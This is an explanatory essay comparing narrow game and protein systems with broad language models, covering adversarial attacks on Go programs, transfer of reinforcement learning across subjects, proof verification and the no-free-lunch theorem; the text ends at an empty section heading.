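AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess, more than 8,000 times as many as the 5,247 that Chessgames.com lists for Magnus Carlsen between 1999 and 2025. The database leaves out most of a player's practice, so a fairer comparison might be with Lee Sedol's lifetime total in Go. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* estimates that he had played about 50,000 games. On average, AlphaZero played that many games of chess every 37 seconds, using 5,000 specialized chips. A person playing one game an hour, day and night, would need about 5,000 years to play 44 million.

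By the same numbers, AlphaZero learned much less from each game than a human grandmaster does, so the grandmaster is far ahead by Chollet's standard of learning efficiency. People also search less. According to a chart in *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), DeepMind's announcement of the final results, a human grandmaster examines hundreds of moves per decision, AlphaZero tens of thousands, and the best conventional engines tens of millions.

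The chess result was controversial at first. ChessBase recounts complaints that AlphaZero had run on a "supercomputer" while Stockfish had been crippled by its settings. DeepMind responded with a longer match under conditions closer to those of a computer championship. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong library of opening moves. These results largely settle the complaint about fairness, although these versions of Stockfish were much older than today's Stockfish 18.

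### AlphaFold and the use of recorded answers

AlphaFold became superhuman at predicting protein shapes without playing against itself. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and a typical chain could in principle take about 10^300 shapes. A computer has no set of rules for quickly checking whether a predicted shape is right, so biologists have to measure the shape in a laboratory, which can take years for a single protein.

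The training data came from those measurements. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) says that about 170,000 structures were known, collected over decades in a public database. In the later interview he gives a figure of about 150,000 and calls it "just about enough data". AlphaFold learned to predict shapes that matched the measured ones, and its developers built some evolutionary and physical constraints into its design. At a 2020 structure-prediction competition, the second version reached the accuracy that laboratory scientists need, with a typical error smaller than the width of an atom. DeepMind then used it to predict the shapes of about 200 million proteins.

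| | AlphaZero | AlphaFold |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Win the game | Match the protein's measured shape |
| Source of examples | Games against itself | Laboratory measurements by biologists |
| Number of examples | 44 million games of chess | 150,000 to 170,000 structures |
| Cost of one more example | A fraction of a second | Often years of work |

AlphaFold's training therefore exceeded a human lifetime of practice in a different way, because it drew on the careers of thousands of biologists. It was also limited to what they had recorded. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's static structure, although real proteins move and interact. AlphaFold 3 added interactions between pairs of molecules, but Hassabis says that modeling a whole cell will take much more.

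### A separate network for every game

AlphaZero's learning method is more general than any of the players it produces. Silver and colleagues used the same method and nearly the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate network for each game from random weights, so nothing the program learned about chess could help it with shogi. Later researchers have loosened this restriction. For example, *AlphaViT* (2024) presents a program that plays several games and handles boards of different sizes.

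### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

A system can fail even in the one game it has mastered. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that ELF OpenGo, a superhuman program trained in AlphaZero's style, often mishandled "ladders", a pattern that beginners learn.

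In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for such weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an attacking program by having it play repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could also use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This attack worked only when KataGo did little or no searching, and a simple rule about when to pass stopped it completely.

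The second attacker exploited a weakness that was harder to fix. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. At 10 million simulations per move, which take over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

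Human amateurs could beat the attacker at Go. But one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from its games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. Other people used the trick against several other leading Go programs.

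KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training, and the original attacker almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and its win rate recovered. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defense and two new ones. The first trained KataGo over nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns improving. The second replaced KataGo's type of network, which combines information from small neighboring areas of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

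| Defender | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, no defense | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo with ring positions in training, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| The same, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| The same, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
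| Go program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The rows involve different attackers, so small differences between them mean little. The defenses helped, but none stopped every new attacker. Against the KataGo from the nine rounds, a separately trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 simulations per move but only 4% at 4,096. Most of the successful attackers used another version of the ring. One found a new trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit and a rule against repeating positions then kept KataGo from recovering.

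### Skill and understanding

KataGo is skilled enough to beat professionals, but whether it understands Go depends on what "understand" means. A modest test is whether a player can apply a known rule to an unfamiliar case. The rule for capturing a ring of stones is the same as for any other group, and amateurs easily learn to apply it. KataGo misjudges the ring despite having played a vast number of games.

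KataGo probably learned a way of judging groups that works for the shapes that normally come up. Its developer suspected that the cause was the type of network, which might judge a group piece by piece and lose track of a large one. The vision transformer's defeat is evidence against this, so Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself. A program that plays only against itself may rarely encounter a ring, and so rarely lose by misjudging one.

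People have exploitable blind spots too. Chess players fall into opening traps, and optical illusions fool nearly everyone. Tseng and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Veerabadran and others on subtle image changes that influence both human and machine perception. The contest with KataGo was also unequal. No opponent has ever practiced for months against a frozen copy of a grandmaster while reading her first thoughts about each move. A person who lost to the same trick twice would change her play, but KataGo's weights stayed fixed during the games.

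This reply is a good reason not to treat a blind spot as proof that a player understands nothing, but it does not explain why KataGo's corrections carried over so poorly to variants of the ring. People can tell a novice how to defend against the ring, and they find its variants about as easy to handle. By May 2024, KataGo had trained on ring positions for well over a year, yet it still lost more than half its games to an attacker that made the ring larger and more oblong.

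## How language models became broad but uneven

AlphaZero's developers picked a game and trained a network to play it. Language model developers start with text on almost every subject, so the model has broad abilities before anyone picks a task for it. Later training improves those abilities far more in some subjects than in others.

### Breadth from varied text

Predicting the next word during pretraining requires different skills in different documents. Continuing a recipe well takes knowledge of which ingredients go together, "17 + 25 =" takes some arithmetic, and a page of Spanish dialogue takes Spanish and some sense of how people answer one another. The same weights have to handle all of these documents, so one network acquires a little of each skill.

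The AI researcher Andrew Ng points out in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* that this breadth is still well short of a person's. A model fresh from pretraining struggles to write in certain styles that many editors could manage. It also can't use simple websites reliably, because the web contains few records of what people clicked on to get through its pages.

Test scores at this stage are already uneven. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba that has had only pretraining. It scored 76% on a set of competition mathematics problems, 42% on graduate-level science questions, 29% on programming problems and 12% on CoQA, a test made up of simple questions about a short passage. The CoQA score probably reflects format more than comprehension, because the test compares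 the model's words with a short reference answer, and a model that only continues text tends to keep writing after it has answered.

### Switching tasks by example

Because a pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, a user can set it a task by starting a pattern. After "chien → dog, cheval → horse, oiseau →", the most probable next word is "bird". After "hot → cold, wet → dry, tall →", it is "short". The model switches from translation to opposites with no change to its weights, whereas AlphaZero needed a new round of training to go from chess to shogi.

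Researchers call this in-context learning. It lasts only as long as the examples stay in the prompt, because the weights don't change. A few examples mostly select a skill the model already has. Two word pairs, for instance, can show a model that it should translate from French, but they are too few to teach it the language.

Developers usually then train the model on thousands of worked answers, which it learns to imitate word by word. After this stage, known as supervised fine-tuning, the model can respond to a plain instruction without being shown examples first.

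### What checkable rewards add

Reinforcement learning needs no worked answer, only a way to score the model's own. In a common version called GRPO, the model answers each problem several times, and a program gives each answer a reward, such as 1 if the final number is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

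Cheng and colleagues used groups of 16. If four of the 16 answers are right, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore depends on earlier training to produce a model that succeeds at least occasionally.

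Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics for 200 rounds of 512 problems each, with the model producing about 1.6 million answers in total. They then measured how often the model solved a problem in one attempt, and what share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. The second figure measures its capability ceiling.

| Test | One attempt, before and after | 1,024 attempts, before and after |
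|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 73.0% → 87.1% | 97.8% → 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
| BoxNet (a reasoning task) | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% |

Accuracy on a single attempt rose on every test, but the ceiling barely moved in mathematics. Each year's AIME consists of two papers of 15 problems, and the ceiling fell by two problems on the 2024 exam and rose by two on the 2025 exam. Training mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. BoxNet is an exception, because the original model could rarely do the task and training raised the ceiling by half.

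### Why a program can score a proof but not an essay

Suppose a model has to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. It might write the numbers as 2m and 2n, add them to get 2m + 2n, and rewrite the sum as 2(m + n), which is even. In a proof-checking language such as Lean, each step has to follow from fixed rules. If the model writes 2(m × n) by mistake, the checker rejects the proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that the aim of formal proof is to take expertise and persuasion out of the process. Any valid proof earns the same reward, even if it is ugly or unexpected.

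Now suppose the task is a tasteful 500-word essay about leaving a childhood home. A program can count the words and check the spelling, but an essay can pass both tests and still be too sentimental. A rule against clichés would penalize a writer who used one ironically. Developers can ask people to score the essays, but readers disagree and work slowly. At two minutes an essay, 1.6 million essays would take one reader about 27 years of full-time work. Another model could score them faster, but training would then favor whatever that model scores too highly, such as length or a familiar kind of lyricism.

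A proof checker has a loophole too, because it checks only the formal version of a theorem. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) warn that an AI can change the meaning of a written proof while translating it into Lean, so the written proof may be wrong even though the Lean proof is valid. They cite OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, where they say the formal proof does not match the written one. The theorem can also change in translation. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), about 38 of 290 machine-checked files that OpenAI released in October 2026 did not state the theorem in the accompanying paper. These mismatches are less of a problem in training, where developers can choose the formal statement in advance and reward only proofs of it.

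### Two proofs from autumn 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which was posed in 1859. Under the hypothesis, all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line, which limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, and six checking programs accepted it. Novaknown reported at the end of the month that no human had read the proof and that nobody could explain why it works.

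People can follow the second proof. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space around, as a rotation does. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable Hilbert space, a kind of infinite-dimensional space, must map some smaller closed subspace into itself, other than the one that contains only zero. In the 1980s, mathematicians found operators with no such subspace on more general spaces, called Banach spaces. On December 2, Anthropic published an operator on a Hilbert space, found by an internal version of Claude, that also has no such subspace. The proof's Lean files total 3,753 lines.

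*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an outside check of the proof. The auditors rebuilt it from its source files and ran it through three separate checkers, which all accepted it. They also traced every definition to make sure the theorem was about Hilbert spaces and not just Banach spaces. When they deleted the word "closed" from the statement, which makes it false, the proof failed as it should have. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has since written a step-by-step explanation of the construction.

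This depth extends beyond a few prominent examples. In October, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results came with complete Lean proofs, and that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. The model produced results on roughly one in eleven of them, so its mathematical ability also has gaps.

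These results are strong evidence of depth in a field where answers can be checked, but weaker evidence that rewards during training produced that depth. A checker also helps while the model is working on a problem, because the model can use it to test an attempt, find the faulty step and try again.

### Does training in mathematics help with other subjects?

If reinforcement learning in mathematics taught a model to reason in general, rewards for checkable answers would deepen its abilities in every field. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) found support for this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers, and the other learned by imitating a larger model's worked answers.

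Both copies improved greatly at mathematics, but the copy trained by imitation lost 27 percentage points on a test of following instructions and 8 on programming. The copy trained by reinforcement learning improved on all eight non-mathematical tests. In a survey of more than 20 existing models, reinforcement learning also carried over to other subjects better than imitation did.

Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with problems from the same collection. They also trained a copy of Qwen on mathematics and programming together, and trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on mathematics. The table shows how many percentage points each model's score changed after reinforcement learning.

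| Test | Qwen, mathematics (Huan and colleagues) | Qwen, mathematics (Cheng and colleagues) | Qwen, mathematics and code (Cheng and colleagues) | Gemma, mathematics (Cheng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | +42.7 | +18.8 | +31.9 | +2.5 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | +10.9 | +5.9 | +7.3 | +0.3 |
| Graduate science (GPQA-Diamond) | +15.1 | +4.9 | +7.3 | −2.2 |
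| Planning (ACPBench) | +54.7 | +11.8 | +17.8 | −4.3 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | +18.2 | +41.8 | +49.3 | +26.3 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | +0.8 | −6.6 | −9.5 | −1.2 |
| Recognizing invented facts (HaluEval) | +5.0 | −6.7 | −5.2 | −1.0 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | not tested | −8.2 | −10.3 | +9.3 |

After training on mathematics, Cheng and colleagues' Qwen model improved on eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics and got worse on six. Their Gemma model improved on four and got worse on ten, but it is a weak test of transfer because it gained so little at mathematics itself.

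The largest gain in the table, 54.7 points in planning, is the least trustworthy. Huan and colleagues recorded a planning score of 10.7% for the untrained Qwen, while Cheng and colleagues recorded 54.3% for the same model on the same benchmark. After training, the two teams' models scored almost the same, at 65.4% and 66.1%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from how Huan's team ran or scored the test on the untrained model. The gains in programming and science are more believable because the two teams' starting scores nearly match.

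Cheng and colleagues explain the mixture of gains and losses by a change in which strategies the model prefers. In their mathematical model, the probability that the trained model uses strategy z on a new problem x′ is proportional to

π₀(z | x′) · Π [π(z | xᵢ) / π₀(z | xᵢ)]^c(x′, xᵢ)

π₀ is a strategy's probability before training, and π is its probability after. The product runs over the training problems xᵢ, and c measures how much the new problem resembles each of them.

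Suppose a model trains on one problem, which raises its probability of using algebra there from 40% to 80% and lowers its probability of using exhaustive search from 60% to 20%. On a new problem with c = 0.5, the untrained model used algebra 30% of the time and search 70%. After training, the weights become 0.3 × √2 = 0.42 for algebra and 0.7 × √(1/3) = 0.40 for search. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives search a probability of 49%, down from 70%. If only search works on the new problem, the training that improved the model on the first problem has made it worse at the new one.

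The model's answers fit this account fairly well. On 240 questions, the average number of different strategies in a set of answers fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was missing from the untrained model's 16 answers to the same question, but the untrained model may use those strategies too rarely for them to appear in 16 answers.

Training on other subjects can also improve a model's mathematics. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a model with 7 billion weights that was trained only on logic puzzles after pretraining, first on worked answers and then by reinforcement learning. The share of very hard mathematics problems that it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) tested six subjects, including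 science, logic and tables of data, and found that conclusions drawn from mathematics and programming did not always hold in the others.

The experiments suggest that when reinforcement learning improves a model's reasoning in one subject, some of the gain carries over to other tasks. The amount depends on the model and the task, and other skills may suffer. The models in these controlled experiments were small (those in the two Qwen studies had less than a tenth as many weights as GPT-3), so larger models may behave differently.

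### Automatic tests or patient engineering

The simplest explanation of why models remain uneven is that some skills are easier to check than others. OpenAI's summary of a March 2026 conversation between the mathematician Terence Tao and Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, makes the related point that AI is especially useful on little-studied mathematical problems when verification is strong. If this is the main cause, a gap in a skill should close soon after someone invents a good automatic test for it, while taste and tact should lag for as long as nobody can score them easily.

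This explanation fits mathematics and programming well, but it fits two other facts less well. Counting the objects in a picture is as easy to check as any task, yet it remained one of the models' weaker categories in Kelly and colleagues' test. Rich data was enough to make fluent prose one of the first things language models did well, even though no program can score it properly.

Ng puts more emphasis on the work developers do one subject at a time. To improve a model's knowledge of a specialty in finance or health care, researchers may have to find or generate large amounts of text, clean it, remove duplicates and paraphrase it. To teach a model to use a web browser, they may build many simulated environments where it can practice a narrow set of tasks. Ng thinks a typical person generalizes much further from much less practice.

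On this view, gaps should close one by one, in whatever order developers choose to work on them, and a neglected skill should stay weak even if it is easy to test. This could explain the trouble with counting. The view fits less well with the puzzle experiment, where mathematics improved without any mathematical practice, although Ng allows for limited generalization.

The two explanations overlap, because a practice environment needs some way of scoring the model. They lead to different predictions for a company that spends heavily on a subject no program can score, for example by collecting millions of expert edits to essays. If Ng is right, the model should improve greatly. If checkability is the real constraint, the model should learn to imitate good editors but not far surpass them the way AlphaZero surpassed human players.

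### Missing self-monitoring

In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) attribute the unevenness to mental abilities that leave little trace in the text people write. Their examples include monitoring one's own work, switching strategy when something fails and continuing to learn throughout life. A finished essay, for instance, doesn't show when its author noticed a problem with the second paragraph.

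Researchers asked three leading models of late 2025 to write a web application for practicing three chess endgames, each with a checkmate in one move. They ran the request ten times per model, and none could do it reliably. The models wrote competent code for a board with draggable pieces, but the positions were often illegal. A chess library that the program had already loaded could have caught the mistake. In separate sessions, the researchers gave one system, Claude Code, repeated feedback, but it kept using the same failing approach. They expect that later models may handle this task, but they regard this kind of failure as hard to predict.

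Their other evidence concerns long tasks. If a task has n steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, it completes the task with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it finishes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. A worker who notices and fixes mistakes should not follow this pattern. Mineault and colleagues look for signs of this by comparing t80, the task length (measured by how long the task takes a person) at which the success rate is 80%, with t50, the length at which it is 50%. If errors occur at a constant rate, t80/t50 is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32. A lower ratio means that, beyond t80, success falls more slowly as tasks get longer.

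| | t80/t50 |
|---|---|
| Constant error rate | 0.32 |
| GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | About 0.3 |
| Models from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos | About 0.2 |
| People | 0.04 |

Between GPT-4 and Mythos, t50 rose from 4 minutes to 16 hours while the ratio stayed about the same. Mineault and colleagues conclude that developers have reduced errors per step but have not given models the human ability to recover from them.

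This evidence is weaker than it looks because the ratio does not measure reliability. The people in the data had a t50 of about 90 minutes, so their t80 was under 4 minutes, while Mythos's was about 3 hours. A group of people with mixed skills could also produce a low ratio without any self-monitoring, since the most skilled would still succeed at tasks too long for the rest.

Mineault and colleagues suggest training models on records of how people think, such as eye movements, spoken commentary during a task and brain activity, starting with about 500 hours of data. If they are right, models will handle longer and longer tasks, but the ratio will stay near 0.2 until developers train on data like this. They attribute the improvement that came with GPT-4 to an expansion of ordinary post-training, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of this prediction. Like Ng's theory, theirs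 traces models' weaknesses to thin training data. The two differ mainly over whether the missing data concerns particular subjects or general habits of thought.

### Re-tuning for each new use

In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) argues that a larger model of the current kind is only a broader narrow system. He accepts that language models cover an enormous range of tasks, but objects that people still have to adapt them to each use by choosing a prompt, fine-tuning the weights or deciding which documents to supply, all of which he counts as tuning. He also points out that a language model cannot change its own structure, so it cannot become a decision tree (a simple chain of yes-or-no questions) when a problem suits one. On his account, scale will not make these models general, and progress depends on systems that set themselves up for a task without human choices.

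The argument applies well to a company that fine-tunes a separate model for every department, but less well to the models of late 2026. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI attributes almost all of its 372 results to a single agent working from a single prompt. A general-purpose model produced an earlier proof, which settled a well-known question about distances between points in a plane. OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* emphasizes that nobody had trained that model specifically for mathematics or aimed it at the problem.

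Needing a prompt does not make a model narrow, though Kriuk could reply that a human still chooses the prompt. A new employee also needs to be told what the job is, and nobody calls her narrow for that reason. The point about structure is also less serious than it sounds, because a model with access to a computer can write and run a decision tree.

The objection still applies to lasting learning. A model can adapt during a task by reading error messages and changing its plan, and benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-3 test how well it does this in unfamiliar settings. But unless the harness saves notes or developers train the model again, it starts the next task with the same weights and without that experience.

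## Whether breadth must cost depth

When Cheng and colleagues trained a language model on mathematics, it got better at contest problems and worse at following instructions. Better training may prevent losses like this, or some may be unavoidable in any broad system. Goldfeder and colleagues think a system always gives up some depth to gain breadth, partly because of a mathematical result, the no-free-lunch theorem.

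### The no-free-lunch theorem

The theorem concerns learning from examples. Suppose there are m possible inputs, each with a correct label of 0 or 1. A learning algorithm receives the labels of n of them, where n is smaller than m, and predicts the rest. In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved that, for every learning algorithm,

average error on unseen inputs, over all possible labelings = 1/2

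The average gives every labeling equal weight, and a coin toss would achieve 1/2. Wolpert explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that he leaves out inputs the algorithm has already seen because its ability to reproduce them could give misleading results.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses bowls of oatmeal as an example. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Each kind is either tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for which bowls are tasty. Suppose a learner has data on six kinds, none of them tasty. Four of the 256 rules fit this data, one for each way of labeling the last two kinds. The table shows how three learners do under each rule.

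| Truth about the last two kinds | Learner predicts neither is tasty | Learner predicts both are tasty | Learner predicts only the second is tasty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is tasty | 0% wrong | 100% wrong | 50% wrong |
| Only the first is tasty | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Only the second is tasty | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Both are tasty | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| **Average** | **50%** | **50%** | **50%** |

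The same happens whatever the first six labels are, so the average over all 256 rules is also 50%.

The no-free-lunch theorem shows that no learner succeeds on every problem, and that success depends on assumptions that suit the problem. It doesn't show that a broad learner must be mediocre or that a narrower one is better. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, illustrate the theorem with a general-purpose classifier that performs moderately on every kind of problem. But in the oatmeal case, each learner is perfect under one rule, half wrong under two and completely wrong under one, so none of them is broader than the others. The only way to do equally well under all four rules is to toss a coin for each untried kind.

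### The case for specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues get from the theorem to a preference for specialists by adding an argument about limited resources. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among more and more tasks, the share for each task falls toward zero. They find the same pattern in nature, where a generalist species carries traits suited to several environments but never the ideal combination for any one. Their main engineering example is AlphaFold, which became so accurate because its developers concentrated on one scientific problem. They think an AI that had to fold both proteins and laundry would be highly unlikely to beat a specialist at folding proteins.

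Goldfeder and colleagues therefore want the field to pursue what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence instead of general intelligence. A system would qualify if it could adapt to exceed people at any task they can do, and to perform useful tasks they can't. They leave open what counts as useful. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns a new task. They expect such systems to combine several kinds of model, including "world models", which predict the consequences of actions.

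The energy argument holds against a system that has to master infinitely many unrelated tasks. It is weaker for a long but finite list, because what a system learns for one task can help with others. A student who learns arithmetic once can use it in accounting, physics and cooking, so she doesn't need to divide her effort three ways.

The no-free-lunch theorem is also a problem for the proposed goal, because it is about learning algorithms and so limits the ability to adapt at least as directly as the ability to perform. Goldfeder and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only useful tasks. But defining general intelligence by the range of tasks people can do restricts the tasks in the same way, and a system that could learn to beat people at every human task would be general by that definition. Their remaining objection is mostly to the word "general". They accept that this is partly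 about semantics, but argue that calling people general encourages researchers to imitate people, which they consider too limited an aim.

### General or universal

The public argument over the word began in December 2025, when LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he used chess as his example, saying that people are weak at the game because they cannot hold enough of the tree of possible moves in memory. Fast Company (2025) quotes his explanation of why people don't notice such limits: "we're general in all of the problems that we can imagine".

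Hassabis's reply, that LeCun was confusing general with universal intelligence, was about what a brain could learn in principle. He conceded that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. He also turned the chess example around. Carlsen may not play perfectly, but Hassabis found it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, invented chess at all. (He was not claiming that machines had already reached this level. A month later, Fortune (2026) reported that he considered current systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI.)

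Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have finite resources, and in chess this matters a great deal. A patient person could in principle carry out Stockfish's calculations with pencil and paper, but at one position per second, day and night, she would need about 16 years to cover what the program can search in a second on the fastest machines. Being able to run any program in principle is also a weak requirement, because an old home computer could meet it with enough added memory. Hassabis's claim is about learning, which also requires finding the right program.

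The invention of chess is better evidence on that point. Humans didn't evolve to design board games, so it suggests that their abilities extend well beyond the tasks that shaped them. It can't settle the argument with LeCun, though, because people could only have invented games they were able to imagine.

The idea of universal intelligence comes from Legg and Hutter. Legg later co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, but *Universal Intelligence* is closer to LeCun's view of human specialization than to Hassabis's. It describes much of the brain as set up to process information from the human senses, and raises the possibility that people score no higher on its measure than some machine-learning algorithms.

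Legg and Hutter's formula halves an environment's weight for every extra bit needed to describe it, which also shows how a broad learner can escape the no-free-lunch theorem. If all environments counted equally, no agent could exploit a pattern, because every continuation of the pattern would be as likely as any other. Legg and Hutter give the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people would continue it with 10, but the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58. An agent that expects 10 does better on average only if simple rules count for more than complicated ones.

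Under these weights, environments with short descriptions count for much more than those with long ones. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, while one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. An agent that earned full reward in one 10-bit environment and nothing elsewhere would outscore an agent that earned full reward in a thousand 20-bit environments and nothing elsewhere.

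With the weights fixed, there is a best possible agent, which Hutter calls AIXI. At each step it considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI has the highest possible average, but it would lose its first games of chess to a program built for chess, because it would have to work out the rules. AIXI is also uncomputable, so no real machine can be AIXI. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to turn the definition into a practical test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the preference for simplicity as a basis for defining intelligence.

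### Why real problems are easier than random ones

A preference for simple rules is useful only if real problems tend to be simple. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that they are. Like Legg and Hutter, they measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Almost every possible set of labels is noise. The chance that any program can shorten a random string by 20 bits or more is at most about one in 500,000. Nothing can learn to predict noise, which dominates the theorem's average. Data from real problems is far more compressible, even when the problems seem to have little in common.

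Goldblum and colleagues tested whether one kind of learner can exploit this shared structure by training networks designed for images on data that had nothing to do with images. They took tables on subjects such as airline delays and turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per column. The networks performed well, even though neighboring pixels were unrelated. Language models are also biased toward simplicity. GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences with more complicated rules, and even untrained GPT-2-style networks tended to produce simple, repetitive sequences.

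Goldfeder and colleagues cite a related theorem from 1997, about searching for the best option rather than learning from examples. It has a similar weakness. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint explain that all search methods tie only if every problem is equally likely and the set of problems is "closed under permutation", meaning that shuffling the values of any problem in the set gives another problem in the set. One example is finding the highest point on a map. Real land rises and falls gradually, so walking uphill is a sensible method. If someone shuffled the heights of all the squares on the map, the result would no longer look like land, and walking uphill would be no better than wandering. Igel and Toussaint conclude that practical sets of problems are unlikely to meet the condition.

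Sterkenburg and Grünwald object more fundamentally that equal weighting amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since six bad bowls of oatmeal would then be no evidence about the seventh. They accept that a learner needs assumptions, but point out that many standard algorithms take these as a separate input, a set of rules the user considers plausible. The algorithm can then be general even though each use of it is specialized, much as AlphaZero used one method for three games but a separate network for each.

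These are good replies to the claim that broad learning is impossible, but they do not show that breadth has no drawbacks. In one of Goldblum and colleagues' experiments, a small image network did well on small sets of photographs and a larger network did well on a large set. A combination that favored the small network unless the data justified the larger one did well on both, but it requires training and running two networks.

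### When several tasks help or hurt each other

Goldfeder and colleagues cite a 2017 survey by Sebastian Ruder as evidence that broad training can do harm. Training a network on tasks with a common structure can improve its performance on each, but tasks can also compete for the network's capacity or push its weights in opposite directions. Researchers call the resulting drop in performance "negative transfer".

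Cheng and colleagues' experiments show signs of both. Qwen improved more in mathematics and programming when trained on both than when trained on mathematics alone, but its ability to follow instructions and use software tools also declined more. The two subjects seem to have helped each other while weakening skills that neither exercised, although differences between the training runs could explain some of this. The training left out the tasks that got worse, so the losses stem more from narrow practice than from broad practice. One task also helped with another in the 7-billion-weight model, which improved at mathematics after training on logic puzzles.

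Many large models reduce competition between tasks with a design called a mixture of experts, which uses only some of the model's weights for each token (a word or part of a word). Goldfeder and colleagues see this as an admission that broad models depend on internal specialization. That may be right, but users still get a single system that covers many subjects. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Ultra, for example, has 550 billion weights and uses 55 billion of them for each token, so its breadth takes up a lot of memory but adds less to the computation per token.

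### Specialists and generalists in contests

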